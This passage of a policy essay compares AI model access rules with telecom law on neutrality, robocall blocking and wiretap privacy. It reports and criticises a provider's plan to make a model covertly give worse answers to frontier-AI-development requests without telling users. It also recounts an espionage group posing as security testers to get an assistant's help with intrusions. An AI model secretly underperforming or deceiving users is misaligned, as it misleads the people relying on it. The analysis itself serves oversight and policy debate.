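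Government agencies need a different remedy, because they want to examine Mythos to assess its risk, and a right to equal treatment as customers would give them at best the terms other customers get. Anthropic had some reason to treat the British institute differently, since it had tested at least 16 models and employed more than 100 technical staff, while the EU's AI Office had trouble hiring. But Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, said the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. Doing so would have triggered binding obligations. If she is right, restricting a model to chosen customers can also weaken a regulator's authority over it. The law should give qualified regulators access to models above a certain capability level, whether or not the public can buy them.

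### Fable 5's hidden limits

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described classifiers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a request triggered one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would be told. Anthropic said fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered any of them.

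Anthropic described a further set of limits only in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its abilities and safety, and not in the announcement. They applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as work on the systems that train them or on AI chip design. In the original wording, preserved by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, these safeguards would "not be visible to the user." Fable would still answer, but less effectively.

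Anthropic listed three ways to do this. It could change the customer's prompt before the model read it, use steering vectors to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or train a small set of extra parameters to alter the model's behavior. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company restricted these requests mainly because it feared that Fable would help other developers build powerful AI with the same risks as its own but without equally good safeguards. Anthropic added that the limits enforced its existing ban on developing competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) reports that a spokesperson later also cited national security, saying the safeguards kept foreign adversaries from using Claude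 to improve their chips.

Anthropic had a separate reason for hiding the limits, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). A visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it until they find a way around it. A hidden one could be narrower, affect fewer innocent requests, and let Anthropic release the model sooner.

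Researchers objected to the limits within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the criticism. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolistic behavior. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried that the limits would hamper people building AI for medical research. Anthropic said the limits would not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

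On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8, like those the other classifiers caught. Anthropic changed only how it applied the restriction, and Fable still would not help with the flagged work.

Anthropic behaved better than Comcast in several respects. It described the limits in a public system card from the start, never denied using them, and dropped the secrecy within days, whereas Comcast changed its story repeatedly over almost a year. But a customer who had not read the system card could waste days on a bad answer and blame something other than the limits, much as Comcast's subscribers might have blamed their own computers.

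Outsiders would also find hidden limits on a model harder to prove than throttling. Investigators could compare the packets one computer sent with those the other received, but nobody outside the provider has a copy of the answer that an unrestricted Fable would have given. Models also answer the same question differently each time. If the full model solved 80 percent of a set of programming tasks and the restricted one solved 70 percent, a tester would need about 300 attempts with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The tester would also need access to the unrestricted model, which Anthropic does not sell to the public.

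Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a provider could use the same techniques to make a model less honest on one subject, or with one group of users. It proposes that providers first promise not to use undisclosed limits, and that outsiders later verify that they comply. Verification should be practical because a provider can run the same tasks with and without its restrictions while an auditor watches. Without verification, the promise would depend on employees to report violations.

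### Preventing harm or protecting a lead

A neutrality law would need something like the network management exception, with safety in place of congestion. The difficulty is that some of Anthropic's limits also help it commercially:

| Restricted activity | Possible harm to others | Commercial benefit to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Theft, or damage to hospitals and power grids | Small, except where customers sell security products |
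| Dangerous biology and chemistry | Mass casualties | Small |
| Distillation | Copies of the model without its safeguards | Competitors cannot cheaply imitate it |
| Developing frontier models | Powerful AI from careless developers | Competitors develop their models more slowly |

The limits on hacking and biology would make sense even if Anthropic had no competitors. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted the visible filters for these subjects, although he found them too sensitive. He objected to the hidden limits on AI development, which he thought served to protect Anthropic's lead.

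Anthropic's system card gives this suspicion some support, since one of its headings calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". But a limit can protect both the public and the provider's profits, so a commercial benefit does not prove that the safety reason is false.

A regulator could learn more by asking whether the provider would lift the limit for an equally careful competitor. If Anthropic is concerned about developers without adequate safeguards, it should be willing to help one whose safeguards match its own. But its ban on competing models applies to every customer, which is much easier to explain as a way to protect its lead than as a safety measure. Anthropic might reply that it has no reliable way to inspect a rival's safety practices.

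The regulator could also check whether the provider itself follows the rule. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while obstructing others who tried to do the same. This undermines the argument that the limits slow the pace of AI development, since the leading company can continue at full speed. It is a weaker objection to the narrower argument about careless developers.

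The secrecy would probably have failed the FCC's "tight fit" test, because Anthropic had an alternative that users could see and adopted it within days, though it warned that they might see more false alarms. The restriction itself is a closer case. It covers an American academic studying how to train models as well as a foreign military contractor, and it does nothing about developers who have a capable model of their own. A limit on optimizing chips for hostile governments would fit the national security rationale much better.

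A company may still have a legitimate interest in protecting its lead. The LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic is entitled to keep others from using its model to develop competing ones, and that its serious mistake was hiding the limits. American antitrust law mostly lets companies refuse to deal with rivals. If Congress adopts a neutrality duty, however, a provider should have to defend such a limit as a reasonable business restriction, without the faster and more lenient treatment that a safety exception would provide.

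### Three ways to police safety-based refusals

The simplest arrangement is to let the provider decide. Anthropic could start Project Glasswing on the day it announced Mythos because it did not need anyone's approval. It could also limit the details of unrepaired flaws to a few organizations. But customers it refuses cannot appeal to anyone else, and companies that already know the provider are likely to get access first. The British banks had no published rule for challenging the delay.

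Published criteria with a right of appeal would be fairer. The criteria could cover an applicant's identity, security controls and line of work, and the provider would have to tell rejected applicants which one they failed. Anthropic's October program is a step in this direction because organizations can apply instead of waiting for an invitation. Appeals should go to someone outside the company who can see confidential evidence.

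This would take longer and require more staff. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will eventually need advanced security tools. If 100,000 applied and each application took two hours to check, the work would occupy about 100 people for a year. Criminals could also study the criteria and set up a company that seemed to meet them. The provider could publish its requirements and keep some of its verification methods secret, but a few refusals would then be harder to challenge.

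The third option is approval by a public body, which could compare customers of several providers and would have no commercial reason to keep a rival out. It would also answer to the public in a way that Anthropic does not. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told POLITICO he was concerned that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle the risks of Mythos.

In June 2026, the US commerce secretary decided which trusted partners could resume using Mythos 5 after a government order had suspended it. OpenAI also obtained clearance for a limited preview of a new model, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal".

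Government approval is likely to be the slowest option, and an attacker may find a flaw while an applicant is waiting. It also requires companies to give a government sensitive information about their weaknesses, and an intelligence agency might want to exploit those weaknesses before anyone repairs them. It may also be unfair to foreigners. The White House's opposition helped keep Mythos from European institutions, and a formal American licensing body might have done the same. Bailey argued that a purely national approach cannot deal with risks that spread between countries' banks.

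The best arrangement would probably combine all three. A provider could choose the first recipients of a dangerous model itself, but after perhaps 90 days it would have to publish criteria and accept applications. A public body would hear appeals. It would approve customers in advance only for the few capabilities that could cause mass casualties, and it could order temporary access for a bank or hospital that met the criteria and faced an urgent threat.

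No public body could review individual refusals in the same way. If a provider handled a million sessions a day and 5 percent triggered a classifier, there would be 50,000 cases to review daily. An auditor could instead examine a sample, measure how often the classifiers blocked harmless work, and check whether they blocked the provider's competitors more often than similar customers. The provider would tell each affected user that it had limited an answer, and roughly why, without revealing the exact trigger. In rare cases, such as a police investigation, it could notify the regulator instead.

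## Robocall rules: a duty to carry calls and a duty to block them

People who receive robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice, need their phone companies to block more of them, whereas Comcast's subscribers needed protection from a company that blocked lawful traffic. American phone companies long had a duty to complete calls, which helped illegal callers as well as honest ones. Since 2017 the FCC has made exceptions, first allowing and then requiring companies to block some calls. A nondiscrimination duty for model providers would need similar exceptions.

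### From completing every call to refusing some

In 2007 the FCC reminded carriers that they could not block or restrict calls, even when they disputed what another company charged to receive them. Without this rule, a carrier could have made some numbers unreachable, but the rule also made blocking legally risky. Carrying a fraudulent call was usually safe and earned the carrier money. Internet calling then made it cheap to place millions of calls and easy to spoof them by displaying a false number on the recipient's phone.

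The FCC began narrowly in 2017, letting phone companies block calls that appeared to come from nonexistent or unused numbers, or from numbers used only for incoming calls, if their owners had asked for the block. Fraudsters could get around this by spoofing an ordinary working number. In June 2019 the FCC let companies block suspicious calls by default, based on signs such as a sudden burst of very short calls, as long as customers could opt out.

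That December, Congress passed the TRACED Act, which directed the FCC to make phone companies adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a system the industry had already developed, on their internet-based networks. Most had to do so by June 30, 2021. The company that puts a call on the network signs it digitally and grades it. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), the company gives an A if it knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number, a B if it knows the customer but has not verified that link, and a C if it has no relationship to the caller. The recipient's phone company can check the signature and use the grade to help decide whether to block the call, though even a caller with an A may be dishonest.

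The FCC also opened the Robocall Mitigation Database in 2021. Voice companies must file a description of how they prevent illegal calls, and other companies may accept calls directly only from those in the database. The database holds more than 11,000 filings, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). When the FCC removes a company, every other company must refuse its calls, so the FCC can act even against a foreign company that it could not easily fine.

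### One illegal call, from the caller to the voter

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, potential voters received 9,581 calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed a number belonging to the household of a former state Democratic Party chair, who had nothing to do with the calls. Different rules applied at each stage:

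1. **The caller:** Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the calls. Federal law prohibits spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm.
2. **The resellers:** Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting Corp., which used the equipment of another company, Life Corp. Life was the customer that the next company in the chain dealt with, so that company could easily overlook Kramer.
3. **The originating carrier:** Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of the calls on the public network. It was supposed to know its customer and grade the calls correctly, but it gave an A to 2,000 calls with a spoofed number.
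4. **Carriers in the middle:** Any company that took calls from Lingo had to check that Lingo was in the database, which it was. It also had to take reasonable steps to make sure that Lingo was not sending a high volume of illegal calls.
5. **The voter's phone company:** It had to verify Lingo's signature and could block calls that looked suspicious. The false A made that less likely.

Investigators can trace such a call backward by asking each company where it got the call. Companies have 24 hours to answer these traceback requests.

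The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty for Lingo, or $1,000 for each call with a false A-level attestation. Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024 (Mintz, 2024). It also agreed to collect business customers' registration records, proof of address and evidence of what they sell, according to the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Kramer received a separate $6 million fine.

One commissioner argued in a statement published by the FCC (2024) that the harm came from cheap voice cloning combined with Lingo's "rubber stamped" calls. Days after the calls, the FCC had ruled that existing robocall restrictions also cover cloned voices, but the ruling required nothing of the company whose software made the recording. The robocall rules put most of the work on the companies that carry calls, whereas a model provider can act when someone asks for the fake voice or the script.

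### Removals from the database and the number of robocalls

In December 2024 the FCC listed more than 2,400 companies with deficient filings. It removed 185 of them on August 6, 2025, according to tlp.law's *FCC’s Enforcement Bureau Releases Order Removing 185 Companies from RMD* (2025). It removed another 1,203 companies on August 25. Those two orders account for nearly all of the more than 1,400 removals since January 2025. The companies had failed to keep their filings complete and up to date, so the total is a poor measure of how many illegal calls the FCC stopped.

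Some later cases concerned conduct. In June 2026 the FCC removed SK Teleco for not adequately answering 16 traceback requests. In October it ordered carriers to block Digital Solutions for failing to deal with suspected illegal calls (Keith (2026), in *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*). On November 13 it removed eight companies that had ignored several traceback requests and gave other carriers two days to block them (Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*).

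Consumer advocates quoted in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) said other carriers had kept accepting SK Teleco's calls despite repeated tracebacks. Carriers earn more when they handle more calls, which gives them a reason not to look closely at where calls come from. ZipDX, a telephone company that analyzes robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it had examined. Grades have not solved this problem. An industry filing reported that 89.4 percent of calls from the ten companies considered the most prolific sources of robocalls had A grades.

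Removed companies can also come back. The FCC suspects that some people file on behalf of companies that do not yet operate, so that a removed company can resume calling under a new name. In July 2026 it asked whether new companies should have to provide a bank's letter of credit, which would be expensive to replace after each removal. It had already proposed a base penalty of $2,500 per call for carriers that fail to check the companies sending them traffic.

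Evidence that robocalls have declined is mixed. YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimates that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, 45.9 billion in 2020, when the pandemic closed many call centers, and 52.8 billion in 2024. These figures include lawful calls such as appointment reminders. Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission fell much further, from 3.4 million in fiscal 2021 to 1.1 million in fiscal 2024. Blocking may have kept more of the worst calls from reaching people, but some people may have stopped complaining. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* still put illegal robocalls in the billions each month in late 2026. The rules have made it easier to identify and expel bad carriers, but there is little sign that they have greatly reduced the number of calls.

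### Callers blocked by mistake

A pharmacy that calls thousands of patients in one morning can look like a robocaller. Under FCC rules, a phone company that blocks calls to its customers must publish a contact for complaints and may not charge callers for using it. If the company finds that it blocked a number by mistake, it must promptly unblock it. It must also send back a code showing that it blocked the call, because otherwise the pharmacy might think nobody answered. Phone companies may not block calls to 911 unless they know without doubt that the calls are unlawful.

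These protections help, but the pharmacy may have to complain separately to each phone company, and its patients may miss their appointments before it gets an answer.

A carrier facing removal from the database gets more formal protection. For most deficiencies, the FCC first notifies the company and gives it a chance to fix the problem. It then issues an order giving the company another 14 days to fix its filing or explain why it should not be removed, before removing it. For willful violations, the FCC gives a single notice and 10 days to respond, which it has proposed cutting to five. A removed company needs the consent of two FCC bureaus to return. In March 2026, the FCC ordered 35 companies it had provisionally reinstated to correct their filings or face removal again.

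### What model providers' bans catch

Model providers ban customers too, and some publish reports about it. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. That November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to try to break into about 30 targets and had succeeded with a small number. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024.

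Bans can therefore stop a large operation with a recognizable pattern, though in both of Anthropic's cases they came after some victims had already lost data. The reports cover only misuse that providers noticed and chose to describe, so they do not show what share of all misuse bans catch. Detection also depends on how much customer content a provider is allowed to read.

A banned user can open a new account under another name or go through a reseller, as in the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026. OpenAI has also found people using several companies' models for one operation, so they may lose only some of their tools when one provider bans them.

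Blocking works better on the telephone network than on model APIs, because every call to an American phone has to end on the network of a company the FCC regulates. If all those companies refuse a caller, the caller cannot reach American phones. But someone banned from Claude can rent chips and run an open-weight model. Bans on API customers are therefore most useful when open-weight models do not yet have the dangerous capability, or when the user lacks the skill to run one.

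### Know-your-customer checks

The FCC's current rule requires originating carriers to take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep customers from making illegal calls, but does not specify them. In April 2026 the FCC considered requiring a name, physical address, government identification number and second telephone number from every new or renewing customer. High-volume customers would also have to state how they planned to use the service and the internet addresses they would call from. The proposal draws on the rules for opening a bank account. Carriers would have to keep the records for four years after a customer left, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026).

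A similar rule for model APIs should vary with the risk. A student who spends $20 a month on a class project should not have to submit a passport. A company that wants to send thousands of requests a minute, or to use a model with fewer safeguards, could reasonably be required to prove its identity, ownership and line of business. A nondiscrimination duty would be compatible with such checks, provided that Anthropic asked rivals for the same documents as other customers of the same size and reviewed them just as quickly.

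Identity checks are more useful for tracing people after misuse than for predicting what they will do. The espionage group that Anthropic described told Claude it worked for a security company testing its clients' defenses. The group would probably have given the same answer on a form asking about its intended use. Requiring verified identities would still make it harder to open hundreds of accounts, because the group would need convincing documents for each.

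The checks also have drawbacks. A database of passport numbers is an attractive target for thieves, and some honest customers lack the required documents. The expense would be hardest on small providers, which have fewer customers to spread it over. They could save money by relying on another provider's earlier check, but the FCC declined to allow this for phone companies because it could create a loophole. For model APIs, a reasonable compromise would let a provider rely on another company's check but hold it responsible if the check was obviously inadequate.

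### Resellers and cloud platforms

A reseller or cloud platform may be the only company that knows who is using a model. Cloud platforms must also handle several developers' rules at once. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, noted that Amazon's cloud service distributed models from seven developers, and that Anthropic's policy differed substantially from each of the other six. Klyman found little evidence that such platforms had built tools to enforce developers' policies.

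In May 2026 the FCC proposed that each carrier collect and verify information about the companies that send it calls, review their compliance, monitor their traffic, and cut them off if they are likely sources of illegal calls. A model provider could have the same duties toward its resellers, which would check their own customers.

Resellers could also tag every request with a code that identifies the end customer without revealing the customer's name. OpenAI already lets developers send an identifier of this kind. If Anthropic saw an attack in requests tagged with one code, it could block that customer without blocking the reseller's other customers. The reseller would have to reveal the name only in a serious investigation.

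Resellers could use grades like STIR/SHAKEN's, giving an A to customers whose identity and business they had verified, a B to those whose identity alone they had verified, and a C to everyone else. The provider could then screen requests from C customers more strictly. But resellers would have the same incentive as phone companies to give everyone an A, so the provider would need to audit a sample of the grades and penalize false ones.

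### Shared warnings and mandatory refusal

When a provider bans someone for a serious attack, warning other providers could stop the attacker from switching to one of them. It could also spread a mistake. If Anthropic wrongly flagged a security researcher and every other provider copied the ban, the researcher could lose access to all the leading models even though no other provider had examined the evidence. Competitors might also use shared warnings to exclude a business they all disliked, which could violate antitrust law.

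A warning should therefore prompt the next provider to investigate, but should not oblige it to refuse service. The warning could describe the conduct, how confident the first provider was, and the payment details or network addresses involved. Warnings should expire unless renewed, and the subject of a false warning should be able to have it corrected.

Mandatory refusal must be based on a public decision. The FCC's database is workable partly because it lists carriers (10,872 in April 2026) rather than the users of 471 million telephone connections. An AI equivalent should mostly cover resellers and hosting companies that repeatedly ignored warnings or hid their customers' identities. It could also include people and companies already under sanctions, whom the draft neutrality law would let providers refuse.

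Every provider would have to refuse a listed company, so none could make an exception for an affiliate or a large customer. The list could stop a reseller from offering a model that the regulator had ordered withdrawn, but it would not let the regulator change the model itself. The list would be much weaker against a company that had already downloaded an open-weight model. Requiring AI companies to get onto an approved list before operating would be riskier, since a slow or hostile agency could keep new competitors out.

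### Which use restrictions to keep

Providers' acceptable use policies list what customers may not do, and their terms of service or model licenses make these policies binding. Klyman compared the April 2024 policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69, while the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi developer, had six. Just over 40 of the 127 concerned content that might be illegal, so most reflected the developers' own choices. The developers rarely explained how they enforced these restrictions.

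In 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ban on political content to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. It also barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China. By 2026 its classifiers could automatically block work on competing models, which it had previously restricted mainly by contract. A regulator would therefore need to examine both the written policy and the software that enforces it.

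Klyman's counts show how widely restrictions varied in 2024. A nondiscrimination rule could treat them as follows:

| Restriction | Developers with an explicit ban, out of 30 | Treatment under a nondiscrimination rule |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | 30 | Keep |
| Weapons | 7 | Keep, even where the request is lawful |
| Medical advice | 8 | Keep if the provider's own products follow it |
| Political content | 9 | Keep if it applies to every party and cause |
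| Building a competing service | 16 | Require the provider to justify it |

The restrictions in the first two rows protect people outside the contract, and the telephone cases on gambling lines support at least the first. The next two are closer to choices about what product to sell. A nondiscrimination duty can let a provider refuse political advertising to everyone, but it should stop the provider from selling it to one party and refusing another. A full common-carrier duty to serve every lawful request would threaten many more of these restrictions.

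A ban on using the provider's answers to train a model would be easier to justify than a ban covering every competing product.

Klyman points out that a developer could ban weapons work in its public policy and still negotiate a custom contract with a weapons manufacturer. Such an exception may be sensible if the manufacturer has better security than other applicants. But secret exceptions to a strict policy can hide discrimination, so a provider that grants them should have to record its reasons and show them to the regulator.

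### Notice and appeal for everyone else

Even an accurate detection system can suspend more innocent customers than guilty ones. Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are planning serious misuse. If the system flags 90 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest, it will suspend 900 guilty customers and 4,995 innocent ones. The provider might still be right to act quickly, but about 85 percent of the customers it suspended would deserve their accounts back.

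The FCC's removal procedures offer a reasonable model. For minor violations, such as a missing document or an unclear product description, the provider would give a business notice and perhaps 14 days to fix the problem before suspending its account. For suspected attacks, the provider could suspend the account at once and give a reason within two days. The reason should at least identify the rule and the general type of conduct. Someone not involved in the decision would review any appeal within a week, and a business that lost its appeal could go to an outside reviewer.

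Safety researchers need a separate route because their work can look like an attack. Klyman cites research in which none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. A provider could register researchers in advance and agree with them on what they may test. This would prevent some mistaken bans and make it harder for an attacker to claim afterward that an intrusion was research.

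Resellers' customers need protection too. In its July 2026 proposal, the FCC asked whether five days would be enough for a carrier facing removal to warn its customers. If a provider cut off a reseller because three of its 500 business customers were attackers, the provider could block those three immediately and give the others a week or two to open direct accounts. They would first have to pass the provider's own identity checks, because the reseller's checks had failed.

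## Call privacy, wiretap access and the monitoring of model use

Phone companies can trace and block many robocalls without listening to them, because a call's number, timing and route are often enough to identify it. To detect misuse, a model provider usually has to examine the request itself. American law lets phone companies learn a good deal about who calls whom but very little about what people say, so applying the same limits to model APIs would rule out much of the monitoring that catches misuse.

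### What a telephone company may listen to

The Wiretap Act (U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, 2023) makes intercepting other people's communications a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Employees of the companies that carry those communications may intercept them if this is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the company's "rights or property". But a public telephone company may not listen in at random, except to check its equipment or the quality of its service.

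Courts worked out the limits of this exception in the 1970s, in cases about the blue box, a device for making free long-distance calls. The caller dialed a toll-free number and then played a tone that ended that call but left the line connected to the long-distance network. The caller then used more tones to dial the number they wanted. The billing system recorded only the toll-free call.

In *United States of America v. James A. Harvey* (1976), the Eighth Circuit described how Southwestern Bell caught one user in Arkansas:

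1. A computer analysis of call records found unusually long calls to toll-free numbers from Harvey's telephone.
2. The company attached a device to the line that printed the numbers dialed and noted any blue box tones.
3. The device detected the tones but failed to print the numbers that followed, so the company added a tape recorder, which usually captured the first two minutes of each call.
4. An employee checked the printout every weekday. If it showed no blue box tone, the employee destroyed it and erased the day's recordings without playing them.

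Employees listened to only four calls in about six weeks, and the court found the monitoring reasonable. It contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a company recorded every call in full for three months despite already having ample evidence.

The Fifth Circuit added in *United States of America v. Michael William Clegg* (1975) that a company needs some reason to suspect a particular subscriber before monitoring that person's line, though less than police need for a warrant. A tip from Clegg's former employee was enough. The company could have had Clegg arrested within days, but the court accepted four months of monitoring because an early arrest might have alerted the device's manufacturer and other users. The Seventh Circuit also read the exception narrowly in *United States of America v. Melvin L. Freeman* (1975), citing the word "necessary" and Congress's concern for privacy.

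Clegg also argued that the company had acted on behalf of the FBI, which would have made its monitoring subject to the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches. The court disagreed because the FBI had not known that the company would record voices. A law requiring model providers to search customers' requests for evidence of crime could therefore face a constitutional challenge that voluntary scanning does not.

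### Customer records and built-in wiretaps

Section 222 of the Communications Act, codified as *Privacy of customer information*, protects call records, such as a call's destination and the details on the bill. Without the customer's approval, a carrier may generally use these records only to provide the service they came from or to protect itself, its users and other carriers from fraud, abuse and unlawful use.

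The privacy rules also protect competitors. A carrier that receives another carrier's confidential information to serve it may not use that information for its own marketing. If a reseller orders 50 lines for a new office building, the supplier can't pass the address to its sales staff. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, told the FCC in 1997 that giving customers control over their records could serve both privacy and competition.

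The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) requires carriers to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and deliver them to the government under a court order, without including anyone else's. The police may not dictate the design of the equipment, and an employee of the carrier must take part in activating each interception. The FCC later extended these duties to broadband and internet calling, and the D.C. Circuit upheld its decision in June 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*.

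The Wiretap Act, Section 222 of the Communications Act and CALEA do little to govern model APIs. The Wiretap Act lets a party to a communication record it, and a customer who sends a request to Claude is communicating with Anthropic. Section 222 binds only telecommunications carriers. CALEA excludes information services, a category that probably includes model APIs. The contract between a provider and a customer therefore largely determines what the provider may do with the customer's requests.

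### How providers monitor requests

A model can't answer an encrypted request, so the provider's machines always handle readable text. Safety classifiers can check that text as it passes through, without storing it. But the provider has to keep a copy of a request if it wants a person to review it or to compare it with later ones.

OpenAI lets customers apply for zero data retention, while Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for use of its Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI has been testing a system that is meant to detect patterns of misuse without retaining data, by sending the company only a narrow safety signal.

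That is fairly close to the device on Harvey's line, which could report a tone without recording a conversation. But the device failed to print the numbers, and Southwestern Bell needed a recording to find out what had happened. A provider that receives only a signal may likewise be unable to tell an attacker from a security tester. It would have to ask for the customer's records, which an attacker could forge or withhold.

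Zero retention also leaves more of the monitoring to the customer. A hospital that knows its staff can probably manage this, but a startup with 100,000 anonymous users may not have the people or the skill.

The cost of reviewers also limits human review. If a classifier flagged 50,000 sessions a day and a reviewer could read 200, the provider would need 250 reviewers to read them all. In practice, it would have to review only the most serious cases, or those that form a pattern.

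### Patterns across many requests

Someone planning to break into a company and extort money might ask a model for five pieces of ordinary office work: a script that lists the computers on a network, help with a login error, a program that compresses and uploads files, a summary of the company's finances, and a firm email demanding payment.

Suppose that in a given month 10 percent of ordinary customers make each request, compared with 80 percent of attackers, and that one customer in 100,000 is an attacker. Each request then multiplies the odds that the customer is an attacker by eight:

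| Requests the provider can connect | Chance that the customer is an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% |
| 2 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 25% |

The calculation exaggerates the effect because it assumes that an ordinary customer who makes one of these requests is no more likely to make the others. A security tester, for example, might make all five in an afternoon. A 25 percent chance would justify having a person read the requests, but not banning the customer automatically.

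If the attacker sent three of the requests to Claude and two to ChatGPT, Anthropic's estimate would stop at 0.5 percent and OpenAI's at 0.06 percent, and probably neither company would investigate. Rules that help customers switch providers also make it easier to split traffic between them. This is a drawback of competition, though attackers can already open two accounts.

A reseller creates a different problem because it may handle all five requests, but the provider receives them mixed with those of thousands of other people. If the reseller does no monitoring of its own, nobody looks at the whole pattern. The same is true of a cloud platform that hosts a model and keeps the records to itself. Codes identifying each end customer would let the provider link that customer's requests when they came through one reseller.

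Telecom law offers useful precedents for traffic that moves between companies. The Wiretap Act lets a company protect another company that helps carry a communication by recording that the communication took place. When a wiretapped subscriber moves onto another network and the mobile carrier loses access to the call, CALEA requires it to make available information that identifies the new carrier. Under a similar rule, a reseller that sends requests to several models could have to tell investigators with a court order which provider received each request.

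### A limit based on purpose

If Congress applied the telephone rules to model APIs unchanged, a provider would need some reason to suspect a customer before examining that customer's requests, but a classifier examines every customer's requests. Southwestern Bell also began with a bulk search, but it searched call records, and the length of the calls gave it reason to suspect Harvey. A model provider's billing records show how many tokens a customer used but little about what the customer used them for.

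The provider also could not monitor except to deliver its service or protect its own rights and property. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, an archived manual for prosecutors, states that companies may not intercept communications for other purposes. Under such a rule, Anthropic could investigate a customer suspected of copying Claude but might not be allowed to look for someone planning a biological attack. Section 222 has a broader exception that protects a carrier's users and other carriers, but the victims of an attack may be neither.

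Having no rule on how model providers use their customers' API data would be bad for competition. A coding startup's requests to Claude contain its instructions for the model, the features it is testing and the tasks at which the model fails. The volume of requests shows how fast the startup is growing. Anthropic could use this information to decide what to add to Claude Code. A promise not to train models on the data would not prevent this, because a product manager can read a usage report without training anything.

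The draft neutrality law would forbid providers to use customers' confidential business information to compete with them. A full purpose limit would also specify what they may do with it:

| Use of a customer's requests | Telephone rules, applied unchanged | Purpose limit |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and repairing faults | Allowed | Allowed |
| Scanning all requests for serious dangers to anyone | Mostly forbidden | Allowed |
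| Investigating suspected copying of the model | Allowed with some reason for suspicion | Allowed with some reason for suspicion |
| Designing or marketing the provider's own products | Forbidden without permission | Forbidden without permission |

Providers would have to ask for permission separately and let customers refuse without losing access, because otherwise every provider would put it in the standard contract. Investigators looking into suspected copying might also come across a competitor's plans. The investigators could use those plans to decide whether to suspend the account but could not pass them to the product team.

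Section 222 lets carriers use aggregate statistics that don't identify individual customers, but a local telephone company that uses them for purposes other than providing its service, such as marketing, must offer them to others on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. A similar rule would be sensible for model providers, but it should also require a minimum number of customers in each group and cap any one customer's share. Otherwise, if a single startup accounted for 80 percent of the requests about legal work, the total for legal work would mostly describe that startup's use.

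Southwestern Bell's procedure is a good starting point for enforcement. Software would check requests first, people would read only what it flagged, and the provider would delete the rest on a fixed schedule. The provider would log every employee who opened a customer's records, and an outside auditor would check whether any product managers appeared in the log. A safety investigator who moved to the product team would still remember what they had read, so a provider might have to keep investigators off competing products for a while. A company with 20 employees would find that difficult, and a lighter version for small providers would avoid giving the largest ones another advantage.

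Before ordering a change to a deployed model, a regulator can also use retained requests to help learn what the model has been doing. If every customer had a zero-retention contract, the regulator would have to collect that evidence from customers one at a time.

### Lawrence's argument about many carriers

Lawrence answers the worry that a market with many model providers would be harder to police by pointing out that telephone companies already cooperate with law enforcement. The three largest US mobile operators together receive thousands of law enforcement requests a day and have special service centers to answer them. Smaller companies such as U.S. Cellular respond too, and the police have learned to work with each company's technology. Lawrence adds the condition that both companies and governments must invest in the necessary staff and systems.

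This is good evidence that many companies can answer questions about a suspect. But the police normally give the carrier a name or number, while a model provider often has to find the suspect itself. Lawrence acknowledges that police work on AI may focus more on detecting and blocking malicious users. The telephone record provides little evidence of how well many companies would do this when each has only part of the pattern.

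### Salt Typhoon

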